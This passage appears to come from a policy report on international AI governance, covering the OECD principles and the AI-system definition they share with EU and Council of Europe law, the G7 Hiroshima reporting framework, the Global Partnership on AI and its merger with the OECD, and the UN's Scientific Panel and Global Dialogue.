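Some of the new wording arguably gives people less protection. Under the 2019 principles, anyone harmed by an AI system was supposed to be able to challenge the outcome using "plain and easy-to-understand information" about the factors and logic behind it. Since 2024 organisations have had to provide such information only "where feasible and useful". Developers of large neural networks, the systems that most need explaining, could say that an explanation is not feasible, because even they cannot fully explain how such a network reaches a particular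 answer.

The OECD presented the change, with some justification, as a clarification of what information organisations should give, and to whom. The current text asks for an explanation only where feasible, but it attaches no such condition to the information people need to challenge an output. Organisations should now also describe a system's capabilities and limitations and, where feasible, the sources of its data. The 2019 version also had a loophole, since information only had to be "appropriate to the context". Still, it is hard to see how a rejected job applicant could contest a decision without some explanation of it.

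The revision also replaced "bias" with "harmful bias" in the passage on risk. According to the OECD report, this meant bias that leads to unfairness or discrimination, or reinforces stereotypes and inequalities. This change is easier to defend, because almost any statistical model is biased in some technical sense. But it lets a company dispute whether a bias is harmful before addressing it.

### One definition, from Paris to Brussels and Strasbourg

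The definition of an AI system is the clearest case of OECD wording entering law. The 2019 version defined it as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. The US Congress used this definition almost unchanged in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which took effect in January 2021.

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed an AI Act that defined AI differently from the OECD. Its definition borrowed the OECD's phrase about human-defined objectives but covered software built with any technique on an attached list, which included ordinary statistical methods. Critics thought the list covered too much and would soon go out of date. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to drop the list and use a definition much closer to the OECD's. The OECD Council adopted a revised definition on 8 November, and EU negotiators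 settled the AI Act a month later with nearly the same wording. The Council of Europe adopted a similar definition in May 2024.

| Element | OECD, 2019 | OECD, November 2023 | EU AI Act, 2024 | Council of Europe convention, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "human-defined" | "explicit or implicit" | "explicit or implicit" | "explicit or implicit" |
| How it produces outputs | not specified | it "infers, from the input it receives" | same as OECD 2023 | same as OECD 2023 |
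| Outputs | predictions, recommendations, decisions | adds "content" | includes "content" | includes "content" |
| What it influences | "real or virtual environments" | "physical or virtual environments" | same as OECD 2023 | same as OECD 2023 |
| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | systems "vary in their levels of autonomy" | keeps the 2019 phrase | same as OECD 2023 |
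| Change after release | not mentioned | systems vary in "adaptiveness" | a system "may exhibit adaptiveness" | same as OECD 2023 |

These changes affect which systems the definition covers. A company could have argued that the 2019 definition excluded its chatbot, because a chatbot trained on billions of pages of text may have objectives that no one wrote down. Adding "content" brings in systems that write text or make pictures. The reference to inference helps separate AI from ordinary software, which only follows rules that a programmer wrote.

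Influence between the OECD and the EU ran in both directions. The Commission's 2021 proposal listed "content" among the outputs two and a half years before the OECD did. The European Parliament's text of June 2023 included "explicit or implicit objectives" and "physical or virtual environments", and the OECD gave alignment with other international processes as one reason for replacing "real" with "physical". Commission officials had sat in the original expert group, and people at the two institutions were probably working from each other's drafts. The OECD gave European, American and Japanese officials a place to agree on the same wording, even when the wording came from elsewhere.

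Countries that share a definition of AI can still regulate it differently. The American act uses the definition to organise federal research and places no obligations on companies that sell AI. In the EU, a product that meets the definition may face a ban or a long list of duties, with fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover for the most serious violations. Those duties are still changing, since the EU amended its AI Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, as White & Case note. A company that sells in both markets can now use one test to decide whether its product is AI, but must meet different requirements in each.

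### The Council of Europe convention

In September 2019, a few months after the OECD adopted its principles, the Council of Europe's governments set up the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence to study whether a legal framework was feasible. In December 2020 the committee reported gaps in existing law and recommended a binding instrument together with non-binding ones. A year later it listed possible elements of a legal framework, and in 2022 a new committee began negotiating the text of a treaty.

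The hardest dispute concerned private companies. The United States and some other participants wanted the treaty to cover only public bodies, while the EU wanted companies included. Under the compromise, the treaty applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them, and each party chooses how to deal with other companies.

The exemptions are also wide. Besides defence and national security, they cover research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

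Ten signatories, including the EU, the United Kingdom, the United States and Israel, signed the convention in Vilnius on the day it opened for signature in September 2024. By October 2026 only the EU had ratified it. The convention cannot bind anyone until three months after five parties have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so at least four more parties must ratify, three of them members.

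The AI convention's slow pace is not unusual. The Council of Europe opened a data protection treaty for signature in January 1981, and it entered into force in October 1985 and later became the basis for laws in dozens of countries. The AI convention could follow the same course, but it has a harder start because the United States signed it under a president who left office four months later and has not ratified it.

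It is also hard to say how much of the convention comes from the OECD, since only the definition shows clear signs of copying. The convention's principles on transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability largely overlap with the OECD's, but the Council of Europe has written human rights treaties since 1950 and would probably have included most of these principles anyway.

### Reporting under the Hiroshima Process

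The OECD's other route to influence was through companies. In May 2023, during Japan's presidency, the G7 started the Hiroshima Process to agree on rules for generative AI. That October, the G7 published guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI, and said that both built on the OECD principles. The code lists 11 actions, such as testing systems before release, reporting their limitations and protecting them against theft.

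The G7 asked the OECD to design a reporting system to follow up on these promises. The OECD took advice from leading AI developers, so companies helped write the questions they would later answer. When the system opened on 7 February 2025, 13 companies had promised to take part, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025). They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Japanese firms.

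Nineteen organisations submitted reports in the first round, according to the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*, and the total for 2025 reached 25. Most reports came from technology and telecommunications companies, but advisory, research and educational institutions also took part, according to Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025). *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists report lengths of 23 pages for Amazon, 18 for Hitachi and 10 for ABEJA, a medium-sized Japanese company.

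In May 2026 the OECD (2026) introduced a simpler version, aimed especially at small and medium-sized companies. It combines tick-box answers with written descriptions to make organisations easier to compare, and invites them to update their reports every year. The questions cover seven themes, including risk evaluation, security, incident management and ways of showing that AI made a piece of content. Organisations submitted 31 reports between June and September, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*. This is a modest increase, given that companies that only use advanced AI can now report too, not just those that develop it.

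Nobody checks whether the reports are true. Participation is voluntary, and the OECD makes each organisation responsible for the accuracy of its own answers. It also warns that being on the public list does not mean an organisation is endorsed or certified as following the code. The reports still have some value because journalists, customers and former employees can compare a company's public answers with its conduct, and a false statement could cause legal trouble in countries that punish deceptive business practices.

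Reporting could also help make national rules compatible if companies could use the same evidence for several purposes. The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, a French AI safety organisation, compared the new questions with the EU AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models. *Bridging frameworks*, written by two of its staff and published by the OECD, reports that 80% of the questions cover matters in the EU rules, and that 58% of those align strongly or partly with the rules. The two staff members called this overlap substantial, but it means that only about 46% of all the questions match an EU requirement even partly. A company that has done its EU paperwork therefore has a good start on its voluntary Hiroshima report, but writing that report alone leaves a company far from complying with EU law.

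### Did the principles change national strategies?

The broadest evidence comes from *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026). Faveri and Bhasin found that 95 countries had a national AI strategy by the end of 2025. They analyzed 74 strategies, excluding those that were not public or not in English and counting updated versions separately. They read each strategy for its goals, its methods and the values it endorsed, and recorded which of a long list of themes it contained.

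| Theme | Strategies that include it, out of 74 |
|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 |
| Building national capacity | 61 |
| Becoming an AI leader | 59 |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 |
| National security as a goal | 15 |

Fewer than 30 strategies encouraged public consultation or focused on laws and regulation. Respect for human dignity appeared in fewer than 35, as did diversity and inclusion. Faveri and Bhasin concluded that governments had converged on general ethical language and economic ambition, but much less on the commitments that would give that language substance. They warned of "ethics washing", which critics of AI principles had also complained about in 2019.

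Faveri and Bhasin did not test whether the OECD influenced this convergence, and they left its causes to later research. The OECD principles call for both trustworthy AI and investment in research, so they may have contributed. But eight of the 74 strategies date from 2017 and 2018, before the principles existed, and Faveri and Bhasin thought that early strategies from Canada, China and Finland had shaped the later ones. Agreement on ethics also predates the principles. By April 2019, Anna Jobin and two colleagues in Zurich had collected 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, most of which called for transparency, fairness and responsibility. A government writing a strategy in 2021 could have found the same ideas in those guidelines, the EU's ethics guidelines or UNESCO's recommendation.

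Countries that never adhered to the OECD Principles use similar language. Nigeria's 2024 strategy emphasises responsible data practices, and the sample also includes strategies from Kenya and Bangladesh. Faveri and Bhasin found that African strategies closely matched the African Union's, perhaps because governments with few AI specialists relied on a regional model. The OECD text may have reached these countries indirectly, through the G20 or other countries' strategies, but the counts cannot show this.

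Only 23 strategies make human rights a goal, which counts against the claim of OECD influence. Human rights are prominent in the principles, so we might expect a higher number if governments had worked from that text. Some strategies may treat rights as a value to respect rather than as a goal, which would narrow the gap. Even so, governments seem to have most readily adopted the parts they already had reason to want, such as research funding and a reputation for ethical AI.

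Faveri works at CEIMIA, a Montreal centre created to support GPAI, one of the institutions that promoted shared AI principles. This connection probably had little influence on the findings, which do not present those institutions favourably. Relying on English-language documents is a more serious limitation, because it may have excluded strategies with different priorities.

Studying how governments drafted their strategies would reveal more about the OECD's influence than counting themes. Unusual phrases, dated drafts and officials who worked on both texts can show where an idea came from, as they do for the definition of an AI system. Comparing Adherents with similar countries that did not adhere, before and after 2019, would also help. For now, there is good evidence that the OECD gave governments a common vocabulary, and some evidence, mostly from governments themselves, that the principles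 influenced particular strategies.

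## The Global Partnership on AI: from a planned climate-style panel to a merger

Some hoped that an expert panel would lead to treaties, but governments first had to create one. In 2018 Canada and France proposed an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. It opened in June 2020 as the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), and its experts ran practical projects instead of trying to establish facts that rival governments would accept. In July 2024 GPAI merged with the OECD's own AI programme.

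### The panel Canada and France wanted

Justin Trudeau and Emmanuel Macron announced the idea on 7 June 2018, just before Canada hosted that year's G7 summit. In the Government of Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), their ministers called for an international study group of government experts and specialists from science, industry and civil society. The group would have a small permanent staff and "work independently" to analyse where AI was heading and how it would affect people. A task force had until the end of the year to recommend how to set up the group.

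In December the group became the International Panel on AI. The Prime Minister of Canada published a proposed mandate, under which the panel would help "guide AI policy development" by analysing subjects ranging from technical progress and the future of work to geopolitics and cultural diversity. It would write reports when its members asked for them, already a departure from the IPCC, which publishes full assessments at regular intervals.

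The two governments published a draft declaration in May 2019. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019), Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, New Zealand and the European Union had expressed interest. The United States was the only G7 country missing. Participants would have to commit to ten shared values, including the protection of democratic institutions, so the founders did not plan to make membership open to all countries, as it is in the IPCC. They intended to launch the panel at the G7 summit in Biarritz that August.

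### Why the United States stayed out, then joined

American officials worried that the panel would slow AI development by setting rigid standards or regulations, according to *G7 science ministers pledge to launch ‘Global AI Partnership’*, a news article on the Dutch government site Rijksoverheid. The Next Web (2020) reported that the White House feared damage to American technology companies, even though the panel would have no regulatory power and its recommendations would not be binding. The Trump administration had also usually been sceptical of multilateral agreements, as Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, acknowledged in comments reported by the South China Morning Post's *US will join G7 artificial intelligence pact, citing threat from China*.

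The name changed during these disagreements. In May 2019 Canada and France still called the body a panel. On 26 August the G7 leaders at Biarritz, including Donald Trump, acknowledged "the Global Partnership on AI, an initiative proposed by Canada and France", in the *Biarritz Strategy for an Open, Free and Secure Digital Transformation* (2019).

*A new institution for governing AI?* (2024), from the American think tank Brookings, is the fullest account of GPAI's history. It attributes the new name to US membership, because the Trump administration did not want any association with the IPCC and climate change. This explanation does not fit the dates, since the new name appeared nine months before the United States agreed to join. American pressure could still be the reason, because Canada and France were trying to win US support and needed US consent to the Biarritz text, but the Biarritz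 text does not explain the change.

Brookings also misdates two G7 presidencies, placing Canada's in 2017 instead of 2018 and France's in 2018 instead of 2019. These mistakes make its chronology unreliable, but GPAI's own documents support much of what it reports about how the partnership worked.

The United States reversed its position in late May 2020, mainly because of China. In an Associated Press interview carried by The Public's Radio as *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China*, Kratsios argued that democracies needed shared principles to counter China's record of "twisting technology" in ways that threatened civil liberties. He was also uneasy about Chinese companies' attempts to shape international standards for facial recognition at a UN agency. Cédric O, the French digital minister, had warned the Americans in January that Western countries needed common rules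 to avoid a Chinese model. Rémi Quirion, Quebec's chief scientist, thought China's rapid progress had convinced Washington that it was better to have partners.

The timing also helped, because the United States held the G7 presidency in 2020. In the White House's *Artificial Intelligence Can Serve Democracy* (2020), Kratsios presented the launch as an opportunity for that year's G7.

Brookings reports that the United States wanted the OECD to host GPAI and the OECD AI Principles to serve as its foundation. Both suited a government that feared new rules, because the principles were already agreed and not binding. But Macron had announced in October 2019 that the OECD would host the secretariat, according to FCC Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*. Canada and France had therefore accepted that arrangement before the United States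 joined.

### How the partnership worked

GPAI began on 15 June 2020 with 15 members. GPAI's *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) lists the seven G7 countries, Australia, India, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia, South Korea and the European Union. India and Singapore were the only founding countries outside the OECD.

A council of ministers set the direction and decided who could join. The secretariat, at the OECD in Paris, organised the council's meetings but had no part in the technical work, which two expert centres supported. The Montreal centre supported the working groups on responsible AI and data governance. The Paris centre, run by the French computing institute Inria, supported those on the future of work and on innovation and commercialisation. The responsible AI group also had a subgroup on the pandemic.

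GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) put the number of experts at 100 to 150. Governments nominated most of them, and from 2021 a few could nominate themselves. They were unpaid and each gave about six to eight hours a month, or the equivalent of roughly four to eight full-time employees in total.

GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022) set out how a project moved through these bodies. A working group proposed it, and a steering committee with equal numbers of government and expert representatives put it into an annual plan. Officials from all the member countries then voted on the plan. The experts did the work with help from one of the centres, sent drafts to the governments for comment, and published the result under their own names.

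### What remained of the climate model

GPAI kept some of the IPCC's wording even after the planned panel was renamed. The IPCC (1998) describes its role as assessing scientific, technical and socio-economic information "on a comprehensive, objective, open and transparent basis", along with options for "adaptation and mitigation". GPAI's terms of reference repeat all of this with AI in place of climate change. In climate policy, "adaptation" means coping with a warmer planet and "mitigation" means cutting emissions, so the sentence almost certainly came from the IPCC. Despite the shared wording, the two bodies had little in common in practice.

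| | IPCC | GPAI before the merger |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Assess published research, without doing its own or prescribing policy | Carry out applied projects, without developing high-level norms or policy or working on defence |
| Government approval | Governments approve the main findings | Experts alone were responsible for their reports |
| Timing | A full assessment every five to seven years | An annual report and a yearly programme of projects |
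| Membership | Any member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization | Countries that accepted the OECD principles and won a two-thirds vote |

The difference in how governments handled the experts' work mattered most for the hope of a treaty. Ouranos' *Understanding the IPCC* (2026) explains that the IPCC's 195 member governments approve each summary for policymakers line by line and by consensus, in consultation with the scientists who wrote it. This is slow, but a government that has accepted a sentence about rising temperatures cannot easily dispute it later in negotiations. GPAI's ministers only had to "welcome and discuss" what the experts sent them, so experts could publish without bargaining over every line, but governments were free to ignore their work.

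Nobody was negotiating a global AI treaty in 2020, so GPAI also had no talks to inform. The IPCC (2024) notes that its own assessments underlie the talks under the UN climate convention, where governments are already looking for agreement. Even a well-regarded GPAI assessment would have needed some other body to act on it.

GPAI avoided the slow cycle that earlier supporters of a panel had criticised, but its annual report mostly summarised the working groups' projects. Its 150 part-time volunteers would have found it difficult to produce a thorough assessment. The IPCC also relies on volunteers, but it has hundreds of lead authors, hundreds more contributors and thousands of reviewers. Governments later set up new efforts to assess AI, first the International AI Safety Report and then the UN Scientific Panel.

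GPAI's membership rules kept out China, whose agreement would have mattered more to any treaty than that of any other country except the United States. The rules did not name China, but applicants had to show that they promoted AI "grounded in human rights", and existing members could expel a country that broke its commitments. The draft declaration of 2019 had already asked for democratic values. Once the United States had joined to counter China, the two governments could not realistically be expected to accept the same findings through GPAI.

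Canada and France never publicly explained why they dropped each part of the climate model. American resistance explains the weaker role in policy reasonably well, and Brookings reports that some large European countries shared the American view. Defence was probably left out because governments rarely let outside experts examine their military plans.

### Control, money and purpose

Brookings blames GPAI's difficulties on its structure, its budget and confusion about its purpose. The analysis is very favourable to the OECD, which it credits with a "proven track record of practical accomplishments" and presents as the solution to all these problems. It appeared two months after the merger was announced, before there were any results to judge. Its criticisms therefore need checking against GPAI's own documents.

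The complaint about structure was that Canada and France controlled the substance of the work. Each had a centre that organised the working groups, and other countries felt they had little say. Brookings argues that other organisations, even the OECD, had no clear way to contribute.

Under the formal rules, this claim is too strong. The 2022 rules limited the centres to operational and administrative help, gave every member a vote on the projects, and invited the OECD into each working group. Members could also ask research institutes in their own countries to support particular projects, and Japan later gained a third expert centre, in Tokyo. But the founders' centres organised meetings, handled project money and ran the election of the experts' chair, and this kind of work can bring a lot of influence without any formal authority.

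Canada and France also had control partly because they paid for most of the support that the experts received. The Canadian government promised the Montreal centre 10 million Canadian dollars over five years, and Quebec promised another 5 million (Byrd, 2020, *2019 G7 Biarritz Summit Final Compliance Report*). Other countries could not easily add to this, because governments find it very hard to give money to another government's institution, so they had little reason to think of the work as theirs.

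Governments could pay the OECD more easily, but some of the founders had not foreseen that the secretariat would need much money. The founders had attracted members by suggesting that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind, such as lending staff. Brookings found that the resulting uncertainty led to frequent staff turnover and made GPAI lose its early momentum.

By 2022 members were expected to fund the secretariat in equal shares, though the payments were still voluntary. They had also agreed in principle to a shared fund for projects, for which the OECD could collect contributions. By 2024 the annual share was €54,000, which would give the secretariat about €1.6 million a year if all 29 members paid. Brookings estimates that a new international body needs at least five to seven million dollars a year, guaranteed for five years. GPAI's centres had separate budgets, which this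 comparison leaves out, but no one had guaranteed the secretariat's income.

The disagreement about purpose was harder to fix. Many experts joined expecting to recommend policies and take part in international policymaking. Governments, including the US government, insisted that officials would make policy in bodies such as the OECD and the European Commission. They wanted GPAI to supply practical tools for carrying it out. Brookings reports that the experts became frustrated and produced few useful results.

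Both sides could cite a text that supported them. The 2018 mandate had promised analysis to guide policy, and as late as 2021 GPAI told prospective experts that they would develop "annual reports and recommendations". The 2022 terms of reference ruled out work on high-level norms or policy, but also expressed the hope that projects would "help inform" members' policymaking. An expert could reasonably read this as an invitation to give advice. The IPCC avoids a similar argument because its authors know that their job is to assess evidence for negotiators elsewhere to use.

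Meanwhile the OECD had a separate network of AI experts, whose work went directly to a committee of government officials. The experts helped produce the definition of an AI system, a way of classifying these systems and a method for tracking AI incidents. People who wanted to influence policy had good reason to spend their limited time there.

### The merger

The immediate cause of the merger was an expiring agreement. Canada, France and the OECD had agreed on hosting arrangements for the secretariat that were due to end in December 2023 (GPAI, 2024). Members tried to negotiate a new agreement that year and failed, so they extended the old one by six months. A working group, which initially had 18 members, met five times between January and May 2024 and proposed two options. GPAI could keep its structure and move the secretariat out of the OECD, or form a joint body with the OECD and keep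 the GPAI name.

Members chose the joint body in March but were still asking for clarifications in June. Officials approved the final plan on 26 June and gave ministers two days to object. The hosting agreement expired on 30 June. India, which chaired GPAI that year, announced the merger with the OECD at a meeting in New Delhi on 3 July.

The new partnership included all 44 countries from both organisations on what the OECD (2024) called "an equal footing". The merger also ended the need to run two secretariats. Most of the partnership's money now comes from the OECD's regular budget, to which OECD members already contribute. Non-member countries pay €20,000 a year, less than half the old share.

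With the merger, governments gained control over what appears under the GPAI name. Previously, experts held half the seats on the steering committee and could publish on their own responsibility. Since the merger, a plenary of member governments has decided by consensus, while experts, companies and trade unions attend as observers. Experts still sit on a steering group, but it only prepares proposals. To pursue a project outside the official programme, they must find their own money, use a separate brand and give governments three weeks to comment.

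This settled the argument about purpose in the governments' favour. It also brought back government approval of reports before publication, a feature of the IPCC that GPAI had lacked. However, most of these reports are OECD policy papers rather than a scientific assessment that China has also accepted. Because approval requires consensus, any one member can hold up a report.

### What GPAI achieved, and what it has done since

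GPAI's best result was its growth from 15 to 29 members in four years, which Brookings considers impressive diplomacy at a time when international cooperation was under strain. Most of the new members already belonged to the OECD, but Argentina, Brazil, Senegal and Serbia did not. The later jump to 44 is much weaker evidence of GPAI's appeal, because the merger brought in the remaining OECD countries automatically.

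GPAI offered countries outside the OECD influence that they could not get at the OECD itself. India is not an Adherent to the OECD AI Principles, but it could join GPAI because the partnership copied the principles into its own rules and let members accept them there. India then chaired GPAI while the partnership's future was being decided. India's membership is a better example of the principles reaching a major non-OECD country than the G20 text is, since GPAI members could in theory lose their place for ignoring the principles.

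The case for the projects is weaker. Working groups gave researchers from different countries a way to build tools and datasets together, which an ordinary committee of officials would not. Members valued this enough to keep the Montreal, Paris and Tokyo centres after the merger. But it is hard to name a GPAI project that changed a government's policy, and even Brookings, which praises the partnership's diplomacy, takes its examples of useful work from the OECD's experts.

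The merged partnership held its first council meeting in Belgrade in December 2024, according to *More partnerships, more insights, better tools*, the OECD AI team's review of the year. Malta and Saudi Arabia have since joined. The OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* now lists 46 countries and the European Union, along with more than 500 experts. Ministers met again in New Delhi in February 2026, alongside the AI Impact Summit.

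Joining now costs less, but the formal requirements are stricter. New members must adhere to the OECD Recommendation, so countries can no longer join the way India did. They must also show that they promote responsible AI grounded in human rights, at home and abroad. Saudi Arabia's admission suggests that existing members interpret this condition generously.

The United States has stayed in GPAI and the OECD. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the government to withdraw from 66 international organisations and agreements, including the IPCC and the UN climate convention, but neither GPAI nor the OECD was on the list (Federal Register, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*, 2026).

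## The United Nations: from advisory reports to a scientific panel and a global dialogue

China never belonged to GPAI, and neither did most developing countries. The United Nations could include all of them, but it moved slowly. Secretary-General António Guterres announced an AI advisory body in 2020 and did not convene it until 2023. A scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue followed, both of which began work in 2026. The panel is closer than GPAI was to what Canada and France first proposed, a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. But neither the panel nor the Dialogue can make rules, and the United States objects to both.

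### The 2019 report and the 2020 Roadmap

The High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation published *The Age of Digital Interdependence* in June 2019. AI was one of several topics in the report, alongside internet access, digital payments and online security. The panel wanted people to be able to explain AI systems' decisions and to be accountable for their use, and it opposed leaving life-and-death decisions to machines. It outlined three models for international digital cooperation, including an expanded version of the UN's annual Internet Governance Forum, but did not choose between them. It did not adopt the AI regime that researchers from Cambridge and Oxford had proposed to it that February.

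Guterres responded in June 2020 with a Roadmap for Digital Cooperation. He counted more than 160 sets of AI principles worldwide and observed that developing countries were largely absent from the discussions and that nobody coordinated the work. He promised an advisory body of governments, UN agencies, companies, academics and campaign groups, which would share good practice and exchange views on standards but take no part in negotiating law.

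### Why the advisory body took three years

Guterres had set up the 2018 panel on his own authority and could have done the same again without the General Assembly's permission. No government could therefore formally block the plan, although some may have discouraged it in private.

A vacancy contributed to the delay. Guterres appointed a technology envoy in January 2021 to carry out the Roadmap, but the envoy went on leave within days, pending an internal investigation. An acting head ran the office until June 2022, when Guterres appointed Amandeep Singh Gill, an Indian diplomat who had led the 2018 panel's staff.

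The plan also competed with the AI ethics text that UNESCO was finishing and with GPAI, which had just started, so another forum for sharing good practice would have added little. In September 2021 Guterres proposed a Global Digital Compact, a political agreement on digital policy as a whole. This made AI part of a longer negotiation among governments.

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made the subject urgent. In July 2023, at the Security Council's first meeting on AI, Guterres said he would convene the advisory body by the end of the year. He launched it on 26 October, six days before the Bletchley summit. He was reviving a 2020 plan, but alarm about the new chatbots probably determined the timing.

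### UNESCO's recommendation and its readiness assessments

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI was the UN system's main product during those three years. It is more specific in places than the OECD AI Principles. It covers education, gender, culture and the environment, and says nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. China adopted it with the other members, although Chinese police use AI for surveillance on a very large scale. The Recommendation is not legally binding, so UNESCO cannot use it to stop them.

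UNESCO's main tool for putting the text into practice is the Readiness Assessment Methodology, a long questionnaire that a national team completes with UNESCO's help. It has five parts:

- **Legal:** whether the country has laws on matters such as data protection, and rules for buying and using AI in government.
- **Social and cultural:** who is online, how far women and minorities take part, and how much the public trusts the technology.
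- **Economic:** the size of the AI sector and the supply of skilled workers.
- **Scientific and educational:** research output, and whether schools and universities teach AI and its ethics.
- **Technical:** networks, electricity, computing power and data.

The result is a country report with recommendations but no ranking. It measures whether a government has the means to manage AI, so a country can do well and still use AI badly.

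Dozens of countries have started an assessment. The best evidence that it affects policy comes from Chile, an early participant, which updated its national AI policy and sent an AI bill to its congress in May 2024. UNESCO presented both as following its recommendations. But Chile already had an AI policy from 2021, and the bill sorts systems by level of risk, much as the EU's AI Act does. The assessment may have helped officials decide what to change, but a government that volunteers for one is probably planning to act anyway. There is no good comparison with similar countries that never took part.

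The United States rejoined UNESCO in 2023, but the Trump administration has since given notice that the country will leave again at the end of December 2026.

### The advisory body and the Global Digital Compact

The body that Guterres convened in 2023 had 39 members and was co-chaired by Carme Artigas, Spain's secretary of state for AI, and James Manyika, a Google executive. *Governing AI for Humanity*, which it published in September 2024, examined seven AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD and G20 principles, GPAI, and the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. Only the G7 countries had joined all seven, while 118 countries had joined none. This was a strong argument for acting through the UN, even if the result was weaker than what a smaller group could agree on.

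The report made seven recommendations: a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a training network, a global fund, a framework for data, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. It did not recommend an international agency with inspection powers, but said governments might need one if the risks became more serious.

Governments adopted the Global Digital Compact a few days later, on 22 September 2024. They agreed to create the scientific panel and the dialogue, which would cost little and committed no government to a policy. For the fund, they only asked Guterres to propose options for voluntary financing. When he launched the Dialogue a year later, Guterres called the Compact "the first universal agreement on AI governance", although UNESCO's 193 members had adopted their own text on AI three years before the Compact.

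Spain and Costa Rica then led seven months of talks on the details. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* reports that the June 2025 draft added a statement that the resolution did not apply to military AI. The General Assembly adopted the final text by consensus on 26 August. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, Iraq warned on behalf of the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, that the bloc's "considerable flexibility" in the talks did not mean it had given up its demand for help in building AI capacity.

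### How the Panel and the Dialogue work

The rules come from the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a four-page resolution.

| | UN Scientific Panel | Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects | Discuss cooperation and share experience |
| Who takes part | 40 experts, each serving in a personal capacity for three years | Governments, companies, academics, technical experts and campaign groups |
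| Output | One summary report a year, plus briefs on particular themes | A summary by two Co-Chairs |
| Money | Existing UN resources and voluntary contributions | The same |
| Limits | No policy prescriptions and no military AI | Up to two days a year, no power to make rules and no military AI |

The Secretary-General recommends 40 members after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports more than 2,600 candidates. Members must disclose conflicts of interest, UN employees cannot serve, and no more than two members can share a nationality or an employer. The United States and China, where most advanced AI comes from, can together fill at most four of the 40 places. This makes it difficult for either country to dominate the Panel, but it also limits how many people with direct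 knowledge of the leading companies can join.

Governments appoint the Panel's experts but, unlike at the IPCC, do not approve its reports. The Panel can therefore work faster and write more freely, but governments can more easily reject findings they never agreed to. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for 134 developing countries before joining an American think tank, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies lose authority when they fail to balance political legitimacy with scientific independence.

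The resolution sets no procedure for settling disagreements among the experts. When the Assembly appointed them, Britain urged them to agree on a procedure and publish it. The Swiss foraus proposal of 2019 had included such a procedure.

Funding is a weakness. The resolution names no sum for the Panel or the Dialogue and adds no new money to the UN budget. GPAI's secretariat had struggled with a similar lack of guaranteed income. Donors to either body must disclose their contributions publicly, which should make it easier to notice if a company or a single government pays for much of the work.

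The bodies' future is also uncertain. Panel members serve until February 2029, but the Assembly scheduled only two Dialogues, in 2026 and 2027. A review of the Global Digital Compact will follow, in which the Assembly may decide whether the arrangements continue. The Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue have a harder job than their predecessors because they must hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. These consultations are the closest thing to a negotiation in the resolution, though any understandings would not be binding.

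### What happened in Geneva

The first Dialogue, on 6 and 7 July 2026, was open to all 193 UN members, and 163 countries sent delegations, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports over 4,200 people from more than 170 countries. On either count, the Dialogue included many governments that had no part in the G7, GPAI or the early summits.

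The organisers had spent six months collecting more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with computing power, data, skills and expert staff) first, while most other groups put safety first. This is a reasonable priority for a government with little computing power and few AI specialists, since it can neither use nor regulate AI without them. But it also means that a forum in which every state counts equally is unlikely to spend most of its time on the dangers that concerned the Bletchley organisers.

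In *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), published on EJIL: Talk!, three legal scholars compared the national statements and found that governments were divided on human rights. The Group of 77 and China, Türkiye and Japan did not mention them, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in international human rights law. Uruguay belongs to the Group of 77, so the bloc's members differ more than its statement shows. Japan's omission is harder to explain because it has promoted principles that include human rights since 2016, and one short statement is poor evidence that its position has changed. The scholars thought access to AI technology was the only common theme likely to lead to real commitments.

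The two Co-Chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas in which they saw views converging:

- AI could do a great deal for development if countries weigh its risks and build their own capacity.
- Unequal access to computing power, data and skills decides who benefits, so poorer countries need investment and help.
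- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government or company can govern AI alone, and the UN is a useful place to meet.

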